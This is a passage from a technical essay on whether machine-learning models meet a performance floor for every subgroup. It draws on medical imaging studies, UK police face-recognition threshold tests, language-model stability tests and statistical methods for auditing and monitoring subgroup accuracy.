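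Sex belongs on the list *G* even though it wasn't the cause of the problem, because the floor applies to each sex whatever the cause of a failure. Alloula and colleagues don't recommend changing the groups used for evaluation. The cause matters for repairing the model. The objection that recorded categories miss the cause is stronger when the failure is spread evenly across them. If chest drains were equally common in both sexes and at all ages, every recorded group could pass while the model failed most patients with a drain. Only better records or a search for hidden groups could reveal that failure. It therefore seems sensible to decide the robustness claim on a list of groups named in advance, including combinations, and to search separately for others. If a group found by that search fails again in new data, it should go on the list for the next test.

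## What happens to groups when conditions change: medicine, face recognition and language models

The wide definition needs a list of conditions as well as a good list of subgroups, but developers usually test a model in one place, at one time and with one setting. Researchers who repeated such tests elsewhere have often found that good results for a group under one set of conditions are weak evidence of how the model will perform for that group under another.

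### From one hospital to another

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to recognise 26 common skin conditions, plus a category for everything else. The 12,024 training cases came from a remote dermatology service with 17 sites in two US states. An answer counted as right if the correct condition was among the model's top three. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on 1,924 other cases from the same service, but 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

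The Colombian patients were slightly older (median age 44 instead of 40). But a composition shift can't widen the gap between age groups, so something must have changed within the groups. Schrouff and colleagues found that three of the 27 categories differed in frequency between the countries even after adjusting for age and sex. The images also differed between the countries for patients of the same age, sex and condition. For women over 65 with one common type of skin growth, the typical US case had three photographs and the typical Colombian case had five. These tests show which parts of the data changed, but not how many of the 12.86 points each change caused.

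Their second model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. They trained it on patients from the general units of a Boston hospital and tested it on patients from the heart units. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worse-served in the general units and among the better-served in the heart units. Looking only at the gap would have missed this change. A developer who had since worked on improving the model for that age group would have been focusing on the wrong patients for the heart units.

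#### Thousands of chest X-ray models

Two models are too few to show how common such failures are. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. They covered four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training algorithms, and trained each combination three times with each of 12 settings. They then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. For each task, they compared groups on the error most likely to delay treatment. In the task of judging whether an X-ray was normal, that error was calling an abnormal X-ray normal. In the other three, it was missing fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart.

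On the Boston data, ordinary training left gaps of up to 30 points between age groups, which special training methods could often close. When the task was detecting enlarged hearts, miss rates differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Both group DRO and a method that removes demographic information from the network's features could eliminate this gap while keeping overall AUC similar.

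Models with the best overall performance in Boston also tended to have the best overall performance elsewhere, for every task and grouping. Gaps between groups carried over less reliably. The correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, meaning that models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. In three more it was positive but weak. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, to −0.50 for collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race. A small gap at the first hospital was therefore a good guide in about half of the combinations, but a developer wouldn't have known which ones.

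A model with almost no gap between groups in one place can have a large one in another. In one example, a model trained in California gave false all-clears to men and women at nearly the same rate, 0.1 percentage points apart. In Boston, the rate rose for both groups, by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a model using only data from the first hospital. One rule was to take the models that performed well overall and choose the one whose internal features contained the least information about patients' age, sex or race. This led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the first hospital.

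More recent work makes that advice look less general. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of adapting Rad-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays, to diagnosis without retraining it. Features from the early layers revealed race least but produced the largest performance gaps, probably because those layers contain less useful information of any kind, including about disease. Yang and colleagues had screened out models that performed poorly overall, so the two results may be compatible. But a developer can't treat a lack of demographic information as a sign that a model will serve every group well.

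The 2024 study is also limited by its network, DenseNet-121, which was already old. Only the Boston and California data recorded race, so the tests in Maryland, Spain and Vietnam could not measure differences by race. The researchers chose the cut-off between a positive and a negative answer separately for each dataset, so a hospital that kept the original cut-off could see larger or smaller gaps than they did.

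#### Newer medical models

The newer evidence is mixed but partly encouraging. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction*, published in 2026, tested a model that uses chest CT scans to detect when the heart is pumping too little blood. The model had an AUC of 0.762 on 8,110 scans from a second institution, and the pattern across groups resembled that at the first institution. Its AUC was highest for men (0.758) when results were split by sex, and for people aged 65 and over (0.752) when they were split by age.

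Even the best-served groups score below the overall figure. The differences are small enough to be chance, but there is also a systematic reason to expect them. The overall AUC includes comparisons between groups, such as ranking an ill older man above a healthy young woman, which may be easy, while the AUC for men compares men only with each other. Reporting just the overall figure would therefore tend to overstate how well the model separates ill from healthy people within any one group. A stable pattern across the two hospitals also doesn't show that performance is acceptable, since the same group may be poorly served at both.

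*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* reports that a model for predicting prolonged opioid use had a lower AUC and larger differences between subgroups when its developers tested it on patients of the US Veterans Health Administration. Performance fell more for patients with depression and patients who had taken opioids before than for other patients, and the model underestimated their risk. Retraining didn't remove the differences in AUC.

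The paper attributes much of this to the higher rate of prolonged opioid use among veterans. The higher rate can be only part of the explanation, because a change in the proportion of long-term users doesn't affect AUC if the records of those users, and of everyone else, look the same as before. The veterans' records probably differed in other ways too. If so, fixing the model takes more than adjusting the predicted risks to a new base rate, which is easy. It also requires data about veterans, to learn what distinguishes those at high risk.

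Two studies of chest X-ray models show how hard it is to interpret a small gap between subgroups. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six models that match images to text and found a similar pattern of gaps between age groups, although the details varied. It calls for more varied test data before anyone draws conclusions about patients aged 18 to 25. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) trained classifiers on one subgroup and tested them on others. For two foundation models, the choice of training subgroup made no significant difference to the results for men. The general-purpose model DINOv2 had no significant gap for any subgroup but also had the lowest typical score, so it would rank best on a test of equal performance but be the first to fail if a minimum score were required.

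### A police search at different thresholds

In face recognition, a change much smaller than moving to another hospital can alter which groups a system serves badly. Changing one number in the settings can be enough, and a series of British tests documents this unusually well.

UK police forces search the Police National Database to identify people in stills from sources such as CCTV, phones and doorbell cameras. They run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software scores how similar the face in the still is to the face in each photograph, and officers review the photographs that score above a match threshold. Raising the threshold returns fewer people who merely look similar, but misses more people who are in the database.

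In December 2025, the Home Office published *Facial Recognition Technologies*, a test of this software (Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5) by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. Testers photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 from each combination of two genders and three ethnic groups. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914.

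The table gives a hit rate and a false positive rate for each group and threshold. The hit rate is the share of searches for volunteers in the database that returned the right person as one of the top two candidates. The false positive rate is the share of searches for volunteers not in the database that returned anyone.

| Hit rate / false positive rate (%) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
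| Asian women | 96.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 0.0 | 99.2 / 3.0 | 100.0 / 20.9 | 100.0 / 48.0 |
| Asian men | 99.0 / 0.0 | 99.6 / 0.4 | 99.6 / 5.3 | 100.0 / 15.8 | 100.0 / 38.6 |
| Black women | 90.1 / 0.0 | 98.0 / 1.2 | 99.4 / 9.9 | 99.5 / 38.5 | 99.7 / 71.6 |
| Black men | 83.0 / 0.0 | 95.3 / 0.0 | 98.9 / 0.4 | 99.5 / 6.2 | 99.9 / 26.8 |
| White women | 92.1 / 0.0 | 96.8 / 0.0 | 98.6 / 0.1 | 98.9 / 3.2 | 99.5 / 14.9 |
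| White men | 90.5 / 0.0 | 97.0 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 0.0 | 99.3 / 1.6 | 99.8 / 8.4 |
| Everyone | 91.9 / 0.0 | 97.4 / 0.2 | 99.0 / 2.7 | 99.5 / 13.1 | 99.8 / 32.6 |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software returns no false matches, but it fails to find Black men more often than any other group. At 0.80, it finds Black men as reliably as it finds anyone else, but almost 10% of searches for Black women return a false match. Which group is served worst therefore depends on both the threshold and the type of error.

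Suppose the floor requires a hit rate of at least 95% and a false positive rate of at most 2% for every group. Of the five thresholds, only 0.85 passes. At 0.90, the software's hit rate is too low for Black and white people of both genders, and at 0.80, its false positive rate is too high for Black women and for Asian people of both genders.

The results also contain a real example of the pattern Kearns and colleagues warned about. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 3.8% for women, 1.5% for men, 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for white people, and no age group exceeded 5.2%. Under a 6% cap, the software would pass for every gender, ethnic group and age band taken separately but fail for Black women, whose rate was 9.9%. The rate for Black men was 0.4%.

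The National Physical Laboratory sets no floor and calls a system equitable if it performs equally across groups, if the differences are not statistically significant, or if they don't matter in practice. At 0.90, the software found 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men, but with 60 women and 51 men in the test, the difference narrowly missed significance. A smaller test would find fewer significant differences, so a system could pass more easily on weaker evidence.

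#### Who bears the errors

A false match mainly affects the person in the database, who may become a suspect. In the test data, the frequency of false matches depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, about 34% of searches for people not in the database would return someone if the search images came equally from all six groups, compared with 13% if the images followed police arrest numbers. This is a pure composition shift, since each group's error rate is the same in both calculations.

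The average is lower, but there is a large imbalance between groups. Black women made up about 1% of the people in the arrest figures that the laboratory used, but they would make up 9% of the top-ranked false candidates. White men made up 69% of the people in those figures, but would make up only 29% of the top-ranked false candidates.

#### The choice of threshold

The Home Office says that, at the setting police used, the software found more than 99% of the people in the database. In the test, the overall hit rate was above 99% only at thresholds below 0.80. At 0.75, the false positive rate was 38.5% for Black women and 1.6% for white men.

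Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police leaders raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Both figures include correct and false matches. If real searches behaved like the test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 would lower the hit rate by only about 8 points, so most of the matches that disappeared would have been false. But CCTV images are usually much worse than the volunteers' photographs, so the police may have lost many correct matches as well.

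According to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the results. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the problem only the week before and was disappointed not to have been told earlier.

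#### A replacement with no errors

The software was also out of date. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec released this version in 2020 and has updated it several times since. The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers. In its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), every threshold between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's scale gave a hit rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for every group.

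This is a large improvement, and it didn't make the system worse for anyone. But when a system makes no mistakes on a test, the results can't show which group would suffer first under harder conditions. Results at thresholds outside that range give some indication. When the testers lowered the threshold until 5% of searches returned a false match, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and between 3% and 7% for the other groups, though the differences by ethnicity and gender were not statistically significant. When they raised it until the overall hit rate fell to 95%, the software found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men. With the older software, a strict threshold had been hardest on Black men. Replacing a model can therefore change which group is most at risk of errors, even when accuracy improves for every group.

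Three differences between the test and police work make it uncertain whether the perfect result will last:

- **Image quality:** The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed. A blurred still will tend to score lower against the right person, and the lowest score for a correct match in the test was 3981.
- **The size of the database:** The police database has about 100 times as many photographs, and each is another chance to find a lookalike. If these chances were independent, a false positive rate of 0.2% in the test would become about 19%. They aren't fully independent, so this shows the direction of the effect and not its size.
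- **The people in the database:** The test used equal numbers from each group. If the police photographs follow the arrest figures, they include around 13 million of white men and 190,000 of Black women, compared with 30,000 of each in the test. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the search image, so false matches could increase much more for white men than for Black women.

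The third difference also applies to the old software. Its false positive rates by group are good evidence of how it behaved on a balanced database, but the pattern may have been quite different in actual use.

According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the recommended settings will be based on these results and other evidence, and the police can change them later as a matter of operational policy. Given what happened to the previous threshold, a claim that the system is robust for every group should specify the setting and apply only while that setting is in use.

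#### What happened in 2026

Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2026) records a minister repeating in February 2026 that the new algorithm could run without statistically significant bias. The Home Office had planned to try it in operational conditions early in the year. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches, and the inspectors will look for wrongful arrests, according to a March answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Their inspection would provide evidence unavailable from the laboratory's tests. The Home Office argues that checks by a trained operator and an investigating officer protect the public from the bias, but the laboratory deliberately tested only the algorithm, not these checks.

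The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face matches as of March 2026. Most of the people arrested were not white. An error rate can't be calculated from these cases, because nobody knows how many searches took place or how many mistakes went unnoticed.

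The National Physical Laboratory has also tested a live system, which compares people passing a camera with a watchlist. Its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* examined three thresholds and found no statistically significant differences between groups at the two higher ones. These results come from the same collection of volunteers, so they don't add independent evidence about other people.

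The best comparison for the wider field is NIST's continuing test of face recognition software. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* summarises how both kinds of error vary by age, sex and race for algorithms that decide whether two photographs show the same person. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the differences persisted in the September results, even as the ranking of the leading algorithms changed. NIST's test is usefully demanding because it measures false matches by pairing photographs of different people of the same sex, age and ethnicity, who are more likely to resemble each other than a random pair. Idemia's perfect score on 401 volunteers is a good result for one product on one set of images, but it doesn't mean that the industry has solved the problem.

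### When the wording marks the group

Testers can blur a photograph of a woman over 65 without changing the group it represents, but altering a text to test a language model can change which group the text represents. The way people write often depends on where they grew up, how long they went to school and which language they learned first.

One way to test a model that reads patients' messages and advises them whether to see a doctor is to take messages in standard English, add spelling mistakes and informal grammar, and count how often the advice changes. This is an ordinary test of output stability. But some patients always write this way, so for them the altered messages represent normal use, and the test also roughly measures how the model treats their group. In the notation of the wide definition, the tester could record the result under either a condition *q*, "informal spelling",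 or a subgroup *g*, "people who spell informally".

The inequality from the section on stability connects accuracy on the original messages with accuracy on the rewritten ones. If the model gives the right advice on 92% of the originals, rewriting changes its advice on 6%, and the right advice stays the same, then the model is right on at least 86% of the rewrites. If the rewrites are also realistic, a tester can use 86% as a lower limit on accuracy for a group whose messages nobody has collected, and the model would pass if the required minimum were 85%.

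Stability matters more for groups when the same people are affected every time. Suppose 10% of messages contain many spelling mistakes, and the model gives wrong advice on 20% of those and 5% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 6.5%. If every patient is equally likely to write the misspelled messages, each gets wrong advice 6.5% of the time in the long run. If the same tenth of patients write all of them, those patients get wrong advice 20% of the time. The model, the messages and the average are the same in both cases, but every group meets a 90% accuracy floor only in the first. In the second, the patients who struggle with spelling fall ten points below it.

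#### When the answer should change

Stability is sometimes the wrong goal. If a message about abdominal pain comes from a woman instead of a man, the best advice may differ because she could be pregnant. A model that gave both the same advice would be stable but might miss a dangerous condition. For a sprained wrist, the same change shouldn't matter. A tester therefore needs to know the right answer to each version of a message, not just how often the answers change.

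Dialects raise a similar problem. A word may have one meaning in standard English and another in a dialect, so an accurate model has to interpret it differently depending on the rest of the message. There is also no neutral reason to treat the standard version as the clean one. If the model misunderstands a message in standard English but understands the dialect version, a stability test counts the correct answer as the failure, just as the audit of face detectors counted newly detected faces as failures.

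#### Rewritten messages and real ones

Rewriting a message without changing its content isolates the effect of wording but misses other differences between groups. People with less schooling may also have different illnesses, mention fewer symptoms or wait longer before asking for help. A tester can separate these effects by using both real and rewritten messages. Suppose the model is right about 92% of real messages from fluent writers and 80% of real messages from less fluent ones. If a careful editor puts the less fluent messages into standard English and accuracy on them rises to 87%, then wording accounts for seven of the twelve points. The other five come from differences in content. Training on varied spelling might recover the seven points, but recovering the other five may require the model to ask follow-up questions.

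The robustness claim depends on whether 80%, the performance these patients actually get, meets the floor. The same reasoning applies to translated tests. Medical questions translated from English test whether the model can handle another language, but speakers of that language may ask about different diseases, medicines and clinics.

The MRI questions in the section on stability showed that wording affects current models. But nobody can tell whether this instability harms a particular group without knowing the correct answers and how different groups word their questions.

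*A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that false reassurance and omissions can do more harm than other mistakes, and that common tests often don't reflect this. A model could give two groups the right advice 90% of the time, but send too many people in one group to a doctor and tell too many in the other to stay at home. A minimum accuracy requirement would treat the groups alike, so a medical model needs a separate limit on false reassurance.

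*FairLLaVA* (2026) tested language models that write reports on chest X-rays. Several, including MedGemma, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-VL2, had small gaps between patient groups but performed much worse overall than the best models. The paper's training method substantially reduced the gaps while keeping overall performance close to that of LLaVA-Rad, a strong model for this task. This held on X-rays from Boston and on a Spanish collection, where the method sometimes did better than LLaVA-Rad. These results are good evidence that developers can narrow a gap without making a model worse for the groups it serves best. However, the groups were based on the patients in the X-rays, so a hospital that let patients ask the model questions about their own X-rays would need to test it again with groups based on how patients write.

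## How an audit would test the claim, and what the rules require

Retesting a model in a new hospital or with new groups is useful only if the testers decide beforehand what result would count against it. That is the main difference between a test and an audit. A test measures how a model behaves. Owotogbe and colleagues define an audit as a judgment of whether the available evidence supports a stated claim. They compiled 44 requirements for robustness audits from 74 research papers and a survey of 128 practitioners. With some additions, an auditor can use these requirements to test a subgroup robustness claim. Such a claim applies the wide definition to a named model and specifies the metric, subgroups, conditions and floor.

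### The audit, step by step

Take a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays at three hospitals. The audit could run as follows:

1. Write the claim before seeing any results. For example: "Version 2.1, at its current settings, is right about at least 80% of X-rays in each of 40 patient groups at each of three hospitals." The 40 groups combine two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups.
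2. Choose the conditions and list the ones left out. Here the conditions are the three hospitals. If nobody tests portable scanners, the claim doesn't cover them.
3. Gather labelled cases for each combination of group and condition. There are 120 of these combinations, or cells. The auditor also checks that the labels are accurate and that the model didn't see the same cases in training.
4. Estimate the model's accuracy in each cell, with an interval that shows how uncertain the estimate is.
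5. Decide. A cell passes if its whole interval is at or above 80% and fails if its whole interval is below 80%. Otherwise the result is undecided.
6. Name the events that will trigger a new test, such as a new version of the model, a new scanner, a different cut-off or a fixed date.

Without an undecided result, the auditor would have to count a lack of evidence as a pass or a fail. An undecided cell means the claim isn't yet supported, though the model may be fine. The remedy is to collect more cases.

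This audit needs only the model's outputs, so the developer can keep the model secret. Finding out why a cell failed usually takes more access. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend stating what the auditor couldn't inspect, who chose and paid for the auditor, and which parts of the system come from other companies. They added the last item after two practitioners noted that it was missing. It matters here because a hospital's model may depend on an outside supplier's foundation model, which the supplier could change at any time.

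Listing groups by recorded attributes makes the audit repeatable, though it doesn't settle which groups to choose. Some fairness audits instead compare each person with the most similar people in the data. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) shows that small errors in the recorded data can change who counts as similar, and so change the audit's result even when the model's predictions stay the same.

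### How far the existing requirements cover subgroups

Only three of the 44 requirements mention subgroups in their short statements. One requires test data that sufficiently cover relevant populations, subgroups and operating conditions. Another requires auditors to identify subgroups and sources of bias in the data, and its longer explanation includes comparing robustness across the groups relevant to the claim. The third requires dashboards that include subgroup outcomes. None sets a minimum level that every group must reach.

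The requirements are still compatible with the wide definition. Owotogbe and colleagues define a robustness claim by its object, promised behaviour, conditions and acceptance criterion, so an auditor can include the list of subgroups and the performance floor in the claim. The framework doesn't require this, and an audit could meet all 44 requirements with a claim about average accuracy, as long as the report also compared the groups.

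The number is small partly because Owotogbe and colleagues left out studies that dealt only with fairness. The practitioners seemed to like the subgroup requirements about as much as the others. Agreement was 86% for data coverage, 84% for identifying subgroups and 77% for dashboards, compared with 81% across all the ratings. But the survey is weak evidence about what experienced auditors think. Only 8% of the people invited responded, 57% of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, and about 40% had less than a year of experience in assessing or auditing robustness. Nobody has yet tested whether the requirements improve real audits.

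### How many cases the audit needs

If a model is right about a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen cases, the usual 95% interval for its accuracy is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A cell with 200 cases and 85% accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of 85% plus or minus 4.9 points, or 80.1% to 89.9%. The cell barely passes, because the lower end is just above 80%. Testing 200 cases in each of the 120 cells takes 24,000 labelled X-rays.

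An auditor who looks at 120 intervals should expect about six of them to miss the true accuracy, since each has a 5% chance of doing so. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each interval then has a chance of only 0.04% of missing, and the 1.96 in the formula becomes about 3.53. These are the resulting margins for a model with 85% accuracy in every cell:

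| Cases per cell | Cases in total | Margin for one cell | Margin corrected for 120 cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 6,000 | ±9.9 points | ±17.8 points |
| 200 | 24,000 | ±4.9 points | ±8.9 points |
| 800 | 96,000 | ±2.5 points | ±4.5 points |

With the correction, a cell with 200 cases needs an observed accuracy of about 88.5% to pass. Getting the corrected margin back down to five points would take about 640 cases per cell, or more than 76,000 in total.

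The auditor doesn't need the correction to test the claim as a whole, provided they accept it only if all 120 cells pass. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 79% in one cell. The auditor can wrongly accept the claim only if that cell's interval lies entirely above the floor, and the chance of this is about 2.5% at most, however many other cells there are. The auditor does need the correction to publish a list of the groups that passed and be confident in every entry. With 120 uncorrected intervals, a few groups below the floor could get onto that list by chance.

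Even without a correction, passing every cell is hard. If a model has a true accuracy of 88% in all 120 cells, it meets the 80% floor, but with 200 cases per cell, about ten cells would come out undecided by chance. A model with 92% accuracy everywhere would pass all 120 more than nine times in ten. So an audit of this size mostly confirms the claim for models far above the floor. For a model closer to the floor, the auditor should plan in advance for a second round of data collection in the undecided cells, because adding cases until a cell passes would make the intervals misleading.

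The audit must be larger still if the metric is sensitivity, because only patients with pneumonia count. At a prevalence of 10%, each cell needs about 2,000 patients to supply 200 with pneumonia, so the 120 cells would need 240,000. Rare groups also make the audit larger if the auditor samples at random. If one patient in 1,000 belongs to a cell, the auditor would have to go through about 200,000 records to find 200 such patients, so it is better to search for them directly.

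An auditor can reduce the number of cases an audit needs. To test blur or sensor noise, the auditor can add it to X-rays already in the audit, because the correct answers stay the same. Testing a new hospital requires new cases. The auditor can also merge subgroups, for example by using two age bands instead of four, but this hides any failure limited to one of the original bands.

Very small cells need a different formula. If the model is right about 20 out of 20 patients, the formula above gives a margin of zero. An exact calculation gives a 95% interval from 83% to 100%, so a perfect score on 20 cases only just meets an 80% floor. *meval* (2025) describes a software toolbox for this kind of analysis. When a group has 50 cases or fewer, the toolbox uses a different method to calculate intervals around the AUC, because the standard method does poorly there. Users can also set a minimum group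 size and limit how many attributes to combine. These settings keep the results readable, but an auditor should report the groups that fell below the minimum as untested.

### Certifying groups and flagging them

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives one method for certifying groups (showing that the model performs well enough for them) and another for flagging groups (showing that it doesn't). Both methods compare each group's score with a target that the auditor chooses, which can be the floor.

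For certification, they calculate a lower bound on the score of every group, such that all the bounds are right at once with 95% probability. In simplified form, the auditor certifies group *g* if

$$\hat M(g) - t\, s_g \ge c,$$

where $\hat M(g)$ is the observed score, $s_g$ measures its uncertainty and *c* is the floor. The multiplier *t* comes from resampling:

1. Draw a new sample from the audit data, with replacement, so that some cases appear twice and others not at all.
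2. For each group, calculate how far its score rises above the original score, relative to its uncertainty.
3. Record the largest of these rises.
4. Repeat this many times, and choose *t* so that 95% of the recorded values are below it.

Resampling accounts for overlap between groups, which the Bonferroni correction does not. This helps when a list includes both women and women over 65, whose scores tend to rise and fall together. Using artificial data, Cherian and Candès calculated bounds for 1,275 overlapping groups at once. The groups were ranges of a single input variable, and the method being audited was supposed to be right 90% of the time. With 95% confidence, it was right at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every range of length 2. The guarantee is exact only for large samples, and the bounds become loose for very small groups.

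For flagging, they use a weaker guarantee, because wrongly flagging a problem does less harm than wrongly certifying a model. They limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. On the COMPAS data, they examined 58 combinations of race, gender and age among 6,781 people. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above the average, with a false discovery rate of 10%. If such an audit flagged 20 groups, one would expect about two to be mistakes. That is accurate enough for deciding which groups to investigate next, but not for a final verdict on any one of them.

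*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses empirical likelihood, which doesn't require resampling. In the paper's simulations, it was several orders of magnitude faster than resampling methods, and its 95% intervals came closer to containing the true value 95% of the time. On the COMPAS data, it flagged Black men under 25 as having a significantly higher rate of positive predictions.

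Their certification rule is much less suitable for the wide definition. They certify a model as fair if the data are compatible with no difference between each group's performance and the target. Suppose the target is 90% accuracy and the model is right about 15 of 20 patients in one group. The usual interval runs from 56% to 94%, which includes 90%, so the model is certified. If it had been right about 150 of 200 patients, also 75%, the interval would run from 69% to 81% and the model would fail. A developer could therefore get a certificate by collecting less data. Under the rule used by Cherian and Candès, the model would not be certified for the small group, because the interval's lower bound is far below the target. To protect small groups, a certificate has to require evidence that the model meets the target. The speed of the newer technique is still useful, and an auditor could probably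 use its intervals with the stricter rule.

### Estimating small cells with data from other cells

Many cells will never have 200 cases. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) required at least 100 test cases per combination of attributes in a standard income dataset, and many combinations had fewer. It proposes adding synthetic cases, which gave estimates much closer to the true performance than the available test data did. This is promising, but a program that generates synthetic patients must learn from real ones, so an auditor has little reason to trust the synthetic patients it produces for a group with very few real ones.

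Another approach is to fit one statistical model to all the cells. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 cases. The simplest such model assumes that sex, age, ethnicity and hospital each raise or lower accuracy by a fixed amount. The auditor then estimates 11 numbers instead of 120, and each estimate draws on thousands of cases.

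But this assumption rules out the pattern that makes combinations worth testing. The imaginary model described earlier was right about 95% of Black men and white women but only 75% of Black women and white men. Its average accuracy is the same for both sexes and both races, so the simple version would estimate 85% for all four groups. The 2024 paper includes a check of how well the assumed structure fits the data, which can reveal such a pattern only if there are enough cases.

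Hierarchical models are more flexible. They estimate each cell as a compromise between its own result and the general average:

$$\hat M_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\hat M_{\text{cell}} + (1-w)\,\hat M_{\text{all}}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

Here τ is how much the true accuracy typically varies between cells, and σ²/*n* is the variance of the random error in the cell's own result. Suppose the model is right about 17 of 25 patients in one cell, or 68%, while its overall average is 88% and cells typically differ by five points. The random error is then typically about 6.5 points, *w* is 0.37, and the pooled estimate is about 81%. Using results from patients in other cells has moved the cell's estimate from twelve points below the floor to one point above it.

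On average, such estimates are closer to the truth than the raw ones, but they are worse for the cells that really are unusual, which are the cells an audit is meant to find. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) measured this problem in a simulation of school test scores for groups of students in US states. For Asian students in Arizona, with about 25 in the average sample, the intervals from a hierarchical model contained the true value only 69% of the time. The paper's own method, which borrows more selectively, raised this to 96%, but the typical error almost doubled, from 4.3 to 8.2 points.

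*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) accepts that such pooled estimates may be more accurate but argues that they don't allow the same statistical and ethical assessment as an ordinary confidence interval. This seems right for the final decision, because whether a group passes should depend on how the model performs for its own members. Pooled estimates are better used earlier, to decide which of the 120 cells most need more data.

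### After release

An audit describes the model and conditions on the day of the test. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reassessing the model at planned intervals and after important changes, including retraining, a new setting, newly discovered attacks and observed failures. One of their practitioners warned against retesting after every minor change. To follow both pieces of advice, an operator has to tell which changes matter, usually before anyone has labelled new cases.

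#### Monitoring without labels

Several methods try to predict a model's accuracy from unlabelled data. One counts how many of the model's answers have confidence above a threshold. Another checks how often separately trained models agree. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between a method's ranking of the models and the ranking by true accuracy, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. For Waterbirds, the CelebA portraits and the CheXpert X-rays, they used only a group that earlier research had identified as the worst-served.

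| Test data | Average of ten methods | Best method | Worst method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.746 | 0.991 | −0.832 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 0.059 | 0.825 | −0.960 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.042 | 0.602 | −0.922 |
| CheXpert, ill women | −0.248 | 0.782 | −0.853 |

On corrupted images, nine of the ten methods worked well. Without the tenth, whose scores tend to fall as accuracy rises, the average correlation would be 0.92. On the worst-served groups, the methods were useless on average, and several ranked the models almost backwards. No one could have picked the best method for each dataset in advance. The method that did best on Waterbirds, which compares the model's average confidence on new and old data, had a correlation of −0.752 on CheXpert.

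The likely reason is that models make some errors with high confidence. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women, for example, will often classify a blond man as dark-haired with high confidence, and a method that relies on confidence then counts the error as a correct answer. Yu and colleagues support this explanation with another image dataset, which they split by type of object so that the groups involved no strong misleading association. On this dataset, the five methods they tried had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 for every group.

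Each of the three subgroup datasets had only 30 models, and ranking models is a different task from checking whether one model is above a floor. But a method that can't tell which models do better on a group seems unlikely to be good at estimating how well any of them does. An operator who relied on these methods would be most reassured about the groups where shortcuts cause the errors.

Monitoring without labels can still trigger a new test. Software can detect that X-rays have become darker, that a hospital is sending more patients over 65 or that the model has started to flag twice as many people, even if it can't measure how these changes affect accuracy. To measure accuracy, the operator needs a steady supply of labelled cases from every group. Repeating the 24,000-case audit once a year would take 2,000 newly labelled X-rays a month, and a drop in accuracy in a small cell could still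 go unnoticed for much of the year.

#### When the model changes

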